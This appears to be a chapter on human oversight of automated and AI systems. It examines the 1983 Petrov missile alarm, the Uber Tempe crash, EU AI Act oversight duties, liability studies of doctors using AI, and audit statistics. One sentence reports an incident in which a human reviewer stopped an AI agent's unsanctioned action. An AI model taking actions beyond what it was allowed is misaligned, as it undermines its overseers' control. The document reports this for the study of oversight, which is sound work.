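Case reports can't show how often rescues happen. People retell successes, while many failures go unrecorded because nobody noticed them. Suppose reviewers rescue 100 of 1,000 AI failures. If half of the rescues are reported, but only 5% of the other 900 failures are, the record will contain 50 rescues and 45 unrescued failures. A reader might conclude that reviewers succeed about half the time, when the true rate is 10%.

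Case reports can also overrepresent failures, because investigators examine a fatal crash, while a test driver who brakes in time may leave only a log entry. Collecting more reports doesn't correct the bias if they reach the public in the same way.

### The missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a network of early-warning satellites. Petrov's task was to review the system's output, although Oko wasn't AI in the modern sense.

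Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The system rated the warning's reliability as "highest", then reported four more launches and changed its message to "missile strike". Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He then had to wait to find out whether he was right, and no missiles arrived.

*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) suggests that sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellite detected missiles by the infrared light from their hot exhaust. That night, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight into the sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches.

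If this explanation is right, the five warnings were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because they all had the same cause. Petrov also said the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and such a clear result made him suspicious. If those checks all relied on the same misleading signal, they would tend to be wrong together, so passing them added little evidence of a real attack.

### Was it intuition?

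The usual account credits Petrov's instincts. *The Man Who Saved the World*, a short history from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a gut feeling that something was wrong. Petrov himself told *The Washington Post* that he'd had "a funny feeling in my gut", according to a note printed with the article by Forden and colleagues.

However, he also had specific reasons to doubt the warning:

- *The attack made little sense.* In a 2004 interview printed in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, Petrov said he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. Five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate.
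- *He knew the system.* Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. The system had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.
- *Other operators saw nothing.* Petrov told the BBC that a separate group monitoring the American missile forces had registered no launches.

The magazine Physics Today adds that ground-based radar showed nothing unusual, but this probably couldn't have helped Petrov with his initial decision. By Forden and colleagues' figures, the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. A missile would therefore not have appeared on radar until roughly 15 minutes after launch. Petrov reportedly made his judgement within five minutes of the alert, when the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had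 been real.

Petrov's judgement only partly meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. Nobody had practised recognising real nuclear attacks, but Petrov had long experience with the software that was supposed to detect them. His argument about the number of missiles was explicit reasoning, and it would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles.

His reasons may also have become clearer in hindsight. He kept silent for ten years, so he gave the published interviews knowing that he had been right. The interviews differ on some details, such as whether he waited about 15 or 23 minutes for confirmation.

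Petrov told the BBC that he thought the odds had been 50-50, and the Sun Journal that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. Rejecting the warning could still have been the better choice. If he dismissed a real attack, the radars could still detect it, although Soviet leaders would lose about half their warning time. If he confirmed a false alarm, he might help to start a nuclear war.

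This is the reasoning behind the formula for the best threshold, but Petrov doesn't seem to have thought about the choice that way. He told the BBC that nobody could have corrected his mistake if he had made one.

### What the procedure required

Accounts of Petrov's orders conflict. The BBC reports that the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readings, and calls his decision a breach of instructions. According to the Sun Journal, he had written the protocol himself and knew that it required him to tell his superiors about the attack. Forden and colleagues, however, write that his centre was responsible for validating satellite warnings before forwarding them, which would make rejecting a false warning part of his job.

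These accounts are compatible if the rules required Petrov both to check the computer and to rely on its readings. Such a procedure gives a reviewer a formal role but little support for disagreeing. The rules set no limit on how long he could think, although every second he took left the leadership less time to respond.

Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false, although popular versions of the story sometimes suggest that he kept it from them. Forden and colleagues think the system may already have sent the warning to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov later described being called and asked for more information. He therefore probably contributed an expert judgement for his superiors to weigh, and may not have been able to keep the alarm from them.

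Whether he prevented a nuclear war is much less certain. Several levels of command stood between his bunker and a launch decision, and someone else might have recognised the error. Soviet forces were also designed mainly to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, so a false alarm alone was unlikely to trigger a launch. He judged correctly under great pressure, but a rescue also has to change the outcome, and nobody can know whether his judgement did.

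Petrov was later reprimanded for failing to fill in the logbook. He believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment. He also thought that his colleagues, who were career soldiers, would have confirmed the attack in his place. If he was right, the Soviet Union's protection against this error depended on who was on duty.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents.

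The car was a modified Volvo driven by Uber's software. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands close to the steering wheel and take over in an emergency. Investigators reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's records and a camera facing her.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
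| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
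| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer away |

The car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop, but its software failed to recognize that she was crossing the road because it did not use her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crosswalk.

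Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The company relied on its operators to handle a familiar hazard that its software wasn't designed for.

### Brakes that did not intervene

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than its normal limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it worried false alarms would cause unnecessary and extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began.

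If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. When the alert sounded in Tempe, the car was less than four metres from the point of impact.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brakes also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

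Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking with 1.4 seconds left. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But in a separate test by Thatcham Research, a standard Volvo sent towards a dummy pushing a bicycle also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system had priority, so that both systems could run together.

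### An operator who wasn't watching

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator looked up only about one second before impact. The recorded speeds and police braking tests imply that the car was then about 18 metres from the point of impact and needed about 20 metres to stop. Even instant, full braking would not have stopped the car in time, though it would have made the collision much less severe.

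The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, a tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Earlier that evening, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Such lapses gave her misleading feedback, as undetected errors did for the claims handler.

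Complacency may not be the whole explanation. The show began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't simply drift during a long, dull drive. Her experience with the car may still have made using the phone seem less dangerous than it was.

### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other used a laptop to monitor the route and record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made recording easier. This allowed Uber to run more cars.

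The NTSB concluded that removing the second person from the car took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. She now had to look away from the road whenever she used the tablet. The second person had also spent part of the time looking at a screen, so we can't assume that they would have seen the pedestrian. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have made it harder for her to watch a television show unnoticed.

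Uber's supervision of the operator didn't make up for her missing colleague. The company banned phone use while driving and had cameras that could reveal it, but managers rarely checked the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

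In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber's occasional checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. The company retrained nine and dismissed nine. It recorded checks only when they revealed a violation, so nobody can calculate how common the problem was. Phone use would have been almost universal if Uber found those 18 in 20 checks, but rare if it made 2,000. The crash became famous, but most trips on which an operator looked at a phone without incident would not appear in the company's records.

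The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to address complacency, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Comparing the two cases

| Step of a rescue | Missile warning | Tempe crash |
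|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves a visible trace | Only five missiles appeared, and other operators saw none | The pedestrian was visible under the streetlights |
| The reviewer notices it | A siren and a red screen demanded attention | The operator was looking down, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| The reviewer judges the machine wrong | Petrov decided that the alarm was probably false, but remained unsure | The operator had almost no time to judge |
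| The reviewer knows what to do | Petrov could report a malfunction | The operator's training covered emergency takeovers |
| The reviewer has the power to do it | Petrov could advise headquarters but didn't control the response | The operator could take over by braking or steering |
| The reviewer acts in time | Petrov reported the malfunction within minutes | The operator started steering 0.02 seconds before impact |

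Petrov and the Uber operator faced different tasks, so their cases don't show that he was good at monitoring and she was bad at it. Petrov had to decide whether to believe a report of a danger that didn't exist, and a siren ensured that he noticed it. The Uber operator had to be watching at the right moment, because the car failed to respond to a real danger and gave no useful warning. If she had seen the pedestrian, she would have had little trouble recognising the danger. Petrov's success therefore doesn't show that he would have stayed alert through dozens of uneventful drives.

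The operator could have stopped the car herself, while Petrov could only influence other people's decisions, but her more direct power was useless without enough time to act. More supervision might have kept her eyes on the road, whereas Petrov mainly needed independent evidence and rules that let him give it proper weight.

Both organisations later made such changes. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the following year to view the American missile bases from a different angle. Sunlight reflected off clouds would then be unlikely to cause false detections by both satellites at once. Uber brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking active and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

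In a more recent case, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) credits a human reviewer with stopping an unsanctioned action by an AI agent, but warns against depending on such vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

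## Authority, liability and the law

Petrov reported that the alarm was false even though his rules gave him little support for disagreeing with the computer. Other reviewers recognise an AI's error but let it pass because overriding the system is forbidden, slow or personally risky.

An employer can forbid overrides by telling staff to apply the program's output in every case, or it can slow overrides down by requiring approval. In Allegheny County, for example, a hotline worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring report uninvestigated. This helps protect children from careless dismissals but makes the program's mistakes harder to correct.

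Personal risk can deter a reviewer from overruling an AI, even one with full authority to do so. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, only two said they trusted the program when it conflicted with their first impression. But a radiologist who doesn't believe an alert may still fear the consequences of dismissing it. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find them. These surveys show why some radiologists might act on alerts they disbelieve, but not how often they do.

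### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses the overseer's authority directly. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseer must be able to do:

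- *Understand* the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions.
- *Remain aware* of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
- *Interpret* the output correctly.
- *Override* the system by ignoring or reversing an output, or by not using the system at all.
- *Stop* the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Providers have to enable this oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool may need less than a complex one. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk.

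Sterz and colleagues include fitting intentions among their four conditions for effective oversight, but the articles cover an overseer's motives less well than power and knowledge. Neither article expressly protects an overseer who overrides the system in good faith and is wrong.

The provision on automation bias is also modest. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but awareness may not be enough to resist it. In the Pakistani chatbot trial, planted errors misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI.

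Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using camera footage to pick out a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it.

How much a second person adds depends on how often both people make the same errors. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, untrained volunteers accepted 21% of false matches at the programs' strictest settings. If two such people made independent errors, both would accept only 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4%. If the same look-alike faces fooled them both, the figure would stay near 21%. Requiring both people to agree would also reject more genuine matches. If each rejected a third of them, again independently, both would confirm only 44%.

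The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. The rule does not apply in these fields if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

### When the duties apply

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

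| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could buy hiring software in 2029 that doesn't comply with Article 14, provided the same version was already on sale in early 2027.

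The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will limit some of the Act's requirements for regulated products. These may include Article 14, but only where other EU law gives at least equivalent protection.

Another change weakens the general duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This matters less for overseers of high-risk systems, who will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

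### Green's objection and a reply

A legal right to override an AI helps only if people can tell when to use it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. He argues that these policies rest on a faulty assumption, since most research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight required.

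He also objects that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives false reassurance about flawed systems and lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility onto junior staff. For example, EU data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A welfare agency with a poor scoring program therefore has a reason to add a caseworker who confirms each score. Even if the caseworker never catches an error, the agency can say that a person made the decision. A court might reject such a token review, but only after somebody challenged it.

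Green's claim about human ability is too sweeping. The Moscow radiologists and the intensive-care doctors caught most of the errors they faced, unlike the participants in the heart-sound trial. Results vary so much that lawmakers can't assume a reviewer will be effective in a particular job, and this is enough to support Green's concern about false reassurance.

The law can require evidence that oversight is effective, instead of only requiring that a person be present. Article 14 already gives regulators a basis for this, because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". Before accepting that a system complies, a regulator could ask how often typical reviewers catch errors and how often they raise false alarms, perhaps measured with planted errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests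 can't easily assess requirements of this kind. For example, an inspector can see whether a stop button works, but needs an experiment to learn whether people press it at the right time.

Green goes further than this reply. He proposes that a government agency justify in writing any use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. If the evidence were insufficient, it could not use the algorithm, even if it was willing to hire more reviewers.

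Requiring evidence has difficulties. A supplier could test reviewers on errors that are easy to see, and results from one version of a system may not apply to the next. A test can also miss the effect of personal risk, since someone who readily rejects a wrong output in an experiment may hesitate when doing so could lead to a lawsuit.

### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish developed the idea by studying several well-known accidents and the media coverage of them.

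The operator is easy to blame. Everyone can see who sat at the controls and failed to intervene, while the design decisions behind the failure may have involved dozens of people over several years. A stop button can make this worse, because it makes the operator look responsible even if the warning came too late for anyone to press it.

The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly. The operator wasn't watching the road, so she wasn't an innocent scapegoat. But an account that blamed only her would have left out Uber's own failings.

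Contracts can also direct blame towards the person who uses the system. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That division is reasonable if doctors can examine the evidence and judge for themselves, but if the software hides the evidence, they are responsible for decisions they cannot make independently.

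Public opinion may push in the same direction. Johns Hopkins University researchers quoted in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) report that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI suppliers, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to a perception that the human operator controls how the technology is used.

### What mock jurors decided

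Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how an AI's finding affects the blame a radiologist receives (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died.

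The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. The radiologist made the same mistake in all of them, but the information about the AI differed. Two versions included an error rate:

- The *false omission rate* is the share of scans marked clear by the AI that do show the disease.
- The *false discovery rate* is the share of scans flagged by the AI that don't show it.

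These were the results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% |
| The AI also found nothing, plus its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, plus its false discovery rate | Less than 72.9% |

When the AI had flagged the lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient, again more than when the AI had missed it too.

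A correct AI alert increased the blame on the radiologist more than a miss by the AI reduced it. In the bleed case, the share siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI flagged the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI missed the bleed, the share was only about six points lower than with no AI, and 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical research, reports no real difference between the missed-bleed and no-AI versions.

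Bernstein suggests that people treat AI as if it never errs, so learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it. That could explain why fewer jurors blamed the radiologist for dismissing an alert when they knew the AI's false discovery rate. It doesn't explain the drop from 50% to a third, because the doctor and the AI agreed in those versions. Perhaps jurors who learned how rarely the AI missed a bleed concluded that this one must have been hard to see.

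An error rate is relevant even though the jurors knew the patient had a bleed. They had to decide whether the radiologist had acted with reasonable care, and dismissing an alert is easier to defend if most such alerts are false.

But the false discovery rate depends on which patients the hospital scans. In the Moscow study, about a third of the scans showed a bleed, and 293 of the programs' 1,349 alerts were false, a rate of 22%. If only 5% of the scans had shown a bleed, and the programs had caught the same share of bleeds and wrongly flagged the same share of scans without one, the rate would have been about 72%. Each side in a trial could quote a figure that helped its case, so the court would need the figure for patients like the one who sued.

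The experiment is a limited guide to real verdicts. Real jurors hear rival expert witnesses and deliberate together. The experiment also covered only cases where the radiologist was wrong. When a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alert, there is usually no injured patient to sue, so juries rarely see correct overrides.

### Would experts judge differently?

Some legal systems rely less on the public's judgement. In Germany, independent medical experts appointed by the court often decisively influence malpractice cases. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 German physicians with 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public.

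Participants all read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor followed that recommendation. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table groups the results by the dose the patient received.

| Who rated the decision | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI | Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against the AI |
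|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For the same dose, the American participants rated a doctor who went against the AI 0.42 points lower than one who followed it, whether the dose was standard or not. The German physicians were more lenient overall, but they also gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected the AI's standard dose. Having experts judge the doctor may therefore not remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

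The results are particularly awkward for a doctor who rejects an AI's unusual recommendation and gives standard care. The American participants rated this doctor about the same as one who followed the recommendation, so standard care may be a weaker defence than one might expect.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude, more positively, that doctors retain discretion when the AI recommends nonstandard care. They also replicated the pattern that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), so it doesn't seem to be specific to one sample. However, both studies used the same cancer case, and the differences were small. Even the lowest average was above the midpoint of the scale, and a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor would lose a lawsuit.

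### How liability distorts overrides

A doctor who thinks an alert is probably false can dismiss it or order another test. Suppose the doctor considers only their own interests. The expected personal cost of dismissing the alert is

cost = P(disease) × P(trial | missed disease) × P(losing | trial) × loss

The doctor would dismiss the alert only if this cost was lower than the trouble of ordering the test. In the brain-bleed experiment, the AI's alert raised the share of jurors siding with the patient from about 56% to 72.9%. If the chance of losing a trial rose in the same proportion, the highest chance of a bleed that the doctor would accept when dismissing the alert would fall by about 23%, for example from 2% to about 1.5%.

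The real shift could be larger, because a permanent record of the alert may also encourage patients to sue, or smaller, because most doctors care about more than lawsuits.

This risk arises mainly when a radiologist dismisses a mark, because the AI may have found a real disease. When a radiologist reports a bleed that the program missed, the main danger is an unnecessary test. The risk therefore mainly discourages radiologists from rejecting the AI's false positives, which made up most of the programs' errors in Moscow.

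Some of this pressure may be useful, because missing a bleed usually does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. But the doctor's threshold should depend on the harm to patients, including harm from extra tests, and fear of being sued is a poor measure of that. Bernstein warns of *defensive medicine*, in which doctors protect themselves by ordering extra scans and examinations that raise costs and make patients more anxious.

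An organisation could reduce the pressure by sharing the decision. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could lower doctors' malpractice risk. Double-checking would also take time that doctors may not have.

### A liability shield for doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants legislators to change who pays for AI errors. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can require a customer to cover a supplier's legal losses.

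In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Its policy would make hospitals, insurers and suppliers responsible if they required physicians to use a product that then caused harm. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

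The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when they couldn't have caught the error. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to verify. A triage program might also misjudge how urgent a case is without the doctor knowing. Making the doctor pay in such cases does little to prevent the next error, but the developer or hospital would have a reason to fix the system if they had to pay instead.

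One argument against a shield is that a doctor who no longer risks a lawsuit for accepting a wrong AI answer has one less reason to look for the error. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI answers when being right earned them more. The AMA itself insists on physician oversight, and at its annual meeting it adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Oversight can be consistent with a shield if doctors remain liable for errors they could reasonably have caught, but a broad shield would remove that liability too.

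A shield could also make overriding the AI riskier relative to following it. In the AMA's proposal, the protection applies when the AI product injures the patient. If a doctor wrongly rejects a correct alert, the injury comes from the doctor's decision, so the shield probably wouldn't apply.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor follows the AI** | No injury from an AI error | The patient may suffer harm, but the shield protects the doctor |
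| **Doctor overrides the AI** | The patient may suffer harm, and the doctor remains liable | The doctor may prevent the harm |

With this shield, following the AI would always be the safer legal choice, even when its advice was doubtful. The shield would give more protection to doctors who accepted bad advice and none to the doctors in Bernstein's two cases. The details would depend on how legislators defined intended use and injury by a product.

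Patients could lose as well. If the law protected the doctor and a licence like the one in Alabama protected the developer, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. The AMA's demand for insurance partly addresses this, but insurance helps only if the developer is legally responsible.

A narrower liability shield could protect any doctor who examined the evidence independently and recorded a sound reason for the decision, whether or not they followed the AI. It would preserve the incentive to check and reduce the penalty for disagreeing. Courts would still have to guard against doctors copying a stock reason into every record.

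The performance data the AMA calls for could help even without a liability shield, because a court can tell jurors about an error rate only if it has one. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and suppliers to monitor how their systems perform. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, opposes requirements to monitor products after they go on sale if those requirements add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

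## Organisational checks that do not depend on one person's attention

Changing who bears the consequences of an AI's errors gives people different reasons to look for them, but even a well-motivated reviewer gets tired and distracted. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that hospitals rely too heavily on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe, and propose design strategies to make that vigilance more effective. Explanations, warnings and forcing techniques have the same aim, but they have had mixed results in experiments and still depend on somebody attending to the case.

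*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) objects that having clinicians approve AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend this arrangement, which assumes that a doctor can reliably catch a complex system's errors while caring for a patient.

*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* uses the term *vigilance dependency* for a process that works only if people stay highly attentive. Some of its interviewees wanted to swap the roles, so that clinicians read the scans and an AI checks their work in the background. If the clinician ignores the AI, the patient still gets an ordinary human reading. But someone has to judge the AI's objections, and a hospital that bought the AI to save reading time would lose that benefit.

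### Three layers of oversight

An organisation can also spread oversight across several people who look at different evidence. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers:

| Layer | Hospital example | What the overseer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an AI-written report | The output for one patient |
| Systemic | A system designer looks for a decline in accuracy over many scans | The AI, the staff's tasks or the way the hospital organises the work |
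| Compliance | A compliance officer finds a problem in patients' reports | Whether the hospital or supplier meets its obligations, for example by ordering retraining |

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County shows why real-time oversight isn't enough. Call workers overruled many of the wrong scores but didn't discover the faulty database queries that produced them. Someone comparing the program's inputs with the original records across hundreds of calls would have had a much better chance of finding the fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* makes a similar point about doctors under time pressure, and suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to find malfunctions across many cases.

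Extra layers of checking can exist formally but be little used, like Uber's video checks on its operators. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that organisations can keep nominal human oversight while losing the time, evidence and authority to scrutinise the AI.

### Auditing for a decline

The simplest systemic check is an audit, in which experts work out the right answers for a random sample of cases and count the AI's errors. Suppose a hospital audits 40 cases a month. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the audit will find about 4 errors on average, with a standard deviation of

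√(40 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 1.9

If the error rate rises to 40%, the average rises to 16. The hospital might decide to investigate whenever it finds nine or more errors.

| True error rate | Average number of errors in 40 cases | Standard deviation | Chance of nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.9 | 1.5% |
| 15% | 6 | 2.3 | 14% |
| 20% | 8 | 2.5 | 41% |
| 40% | 16 | 3.1 | over 99% |

Individual doctors would have much more trouble noticing the same decline. If 20 doctors each handled two of the 40 cases, 36% of them would encounter no errors even with an error rate of 40%. The others would encounter one or two and, even if they recognised them, could easily put them down to bad luck.

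The heart-sound trial allows a rough comparison. The AI was wrong on four of the ten recordings in the second block. A system with a 10% error rate would make at least four errors in ten cases only about 1% of the time, so an auditor who had the correct answers would have had good reason to investigate after 20 recordings. Most participants didn't report a change after 40, even when the researchers asked.

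Small audits can reveal a collapse in performance but often miss a modest decline. An audit of 40 cases would usually miss a doubling of the error rate from 10% to 20%. With 400 cases and an alarm threshold of 53 errors, the hospital would detect a rise from 10% to 15% about 85% of the time, with a false alarm risk similar to that of the smaller audit. But if an expert needs 15 minutes per case, the larger audit takes 100 hours instead of 10.

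The sample also has to be random. If the hospital audits only cases where a doctor overruled the AI, it will miss the AI's errors that doctors accepted.

An imperfect audit can still reveal a change in an AI's error rate, even if experts disagree about the right answers, as the clinicians in Chen and colleagues' study did. Suppose the auditors miss 20% of the AI's errors and wrongly criticise 5% of its correct outputs. If the true error rate rose from 10% to 40%, the measured rate would still rise from 12.5% to 35%.

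It is a more serious problem if auditors make the same mistakes as the AI, because they would not notice a decline caused by those mistakes. Auditors should therefore reach their own answers before seeing the AI's, which the experts in the Moscow study of head scans did not do.

Some hospitals can't afford any of this. They could share results, but Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) that there is no obvious way to do so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might hear about an injury clearly linked to AI, but probably not about worse performance for one group of patients. Medical experts have called for measurement tools similar to those that track the effects of drugs (Stanford Medicine, 2025).

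Shared results can't replace local audits entirely. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes a program for detecting pneumonia that worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease.

### Adding a second reviewer

An audit usually comes too late to help the patients whose cases it samples. A second reviewer, as required by the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches, can catch an error before it takes effect, but adds little if both people miss the same things.

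If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the AI's errors, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

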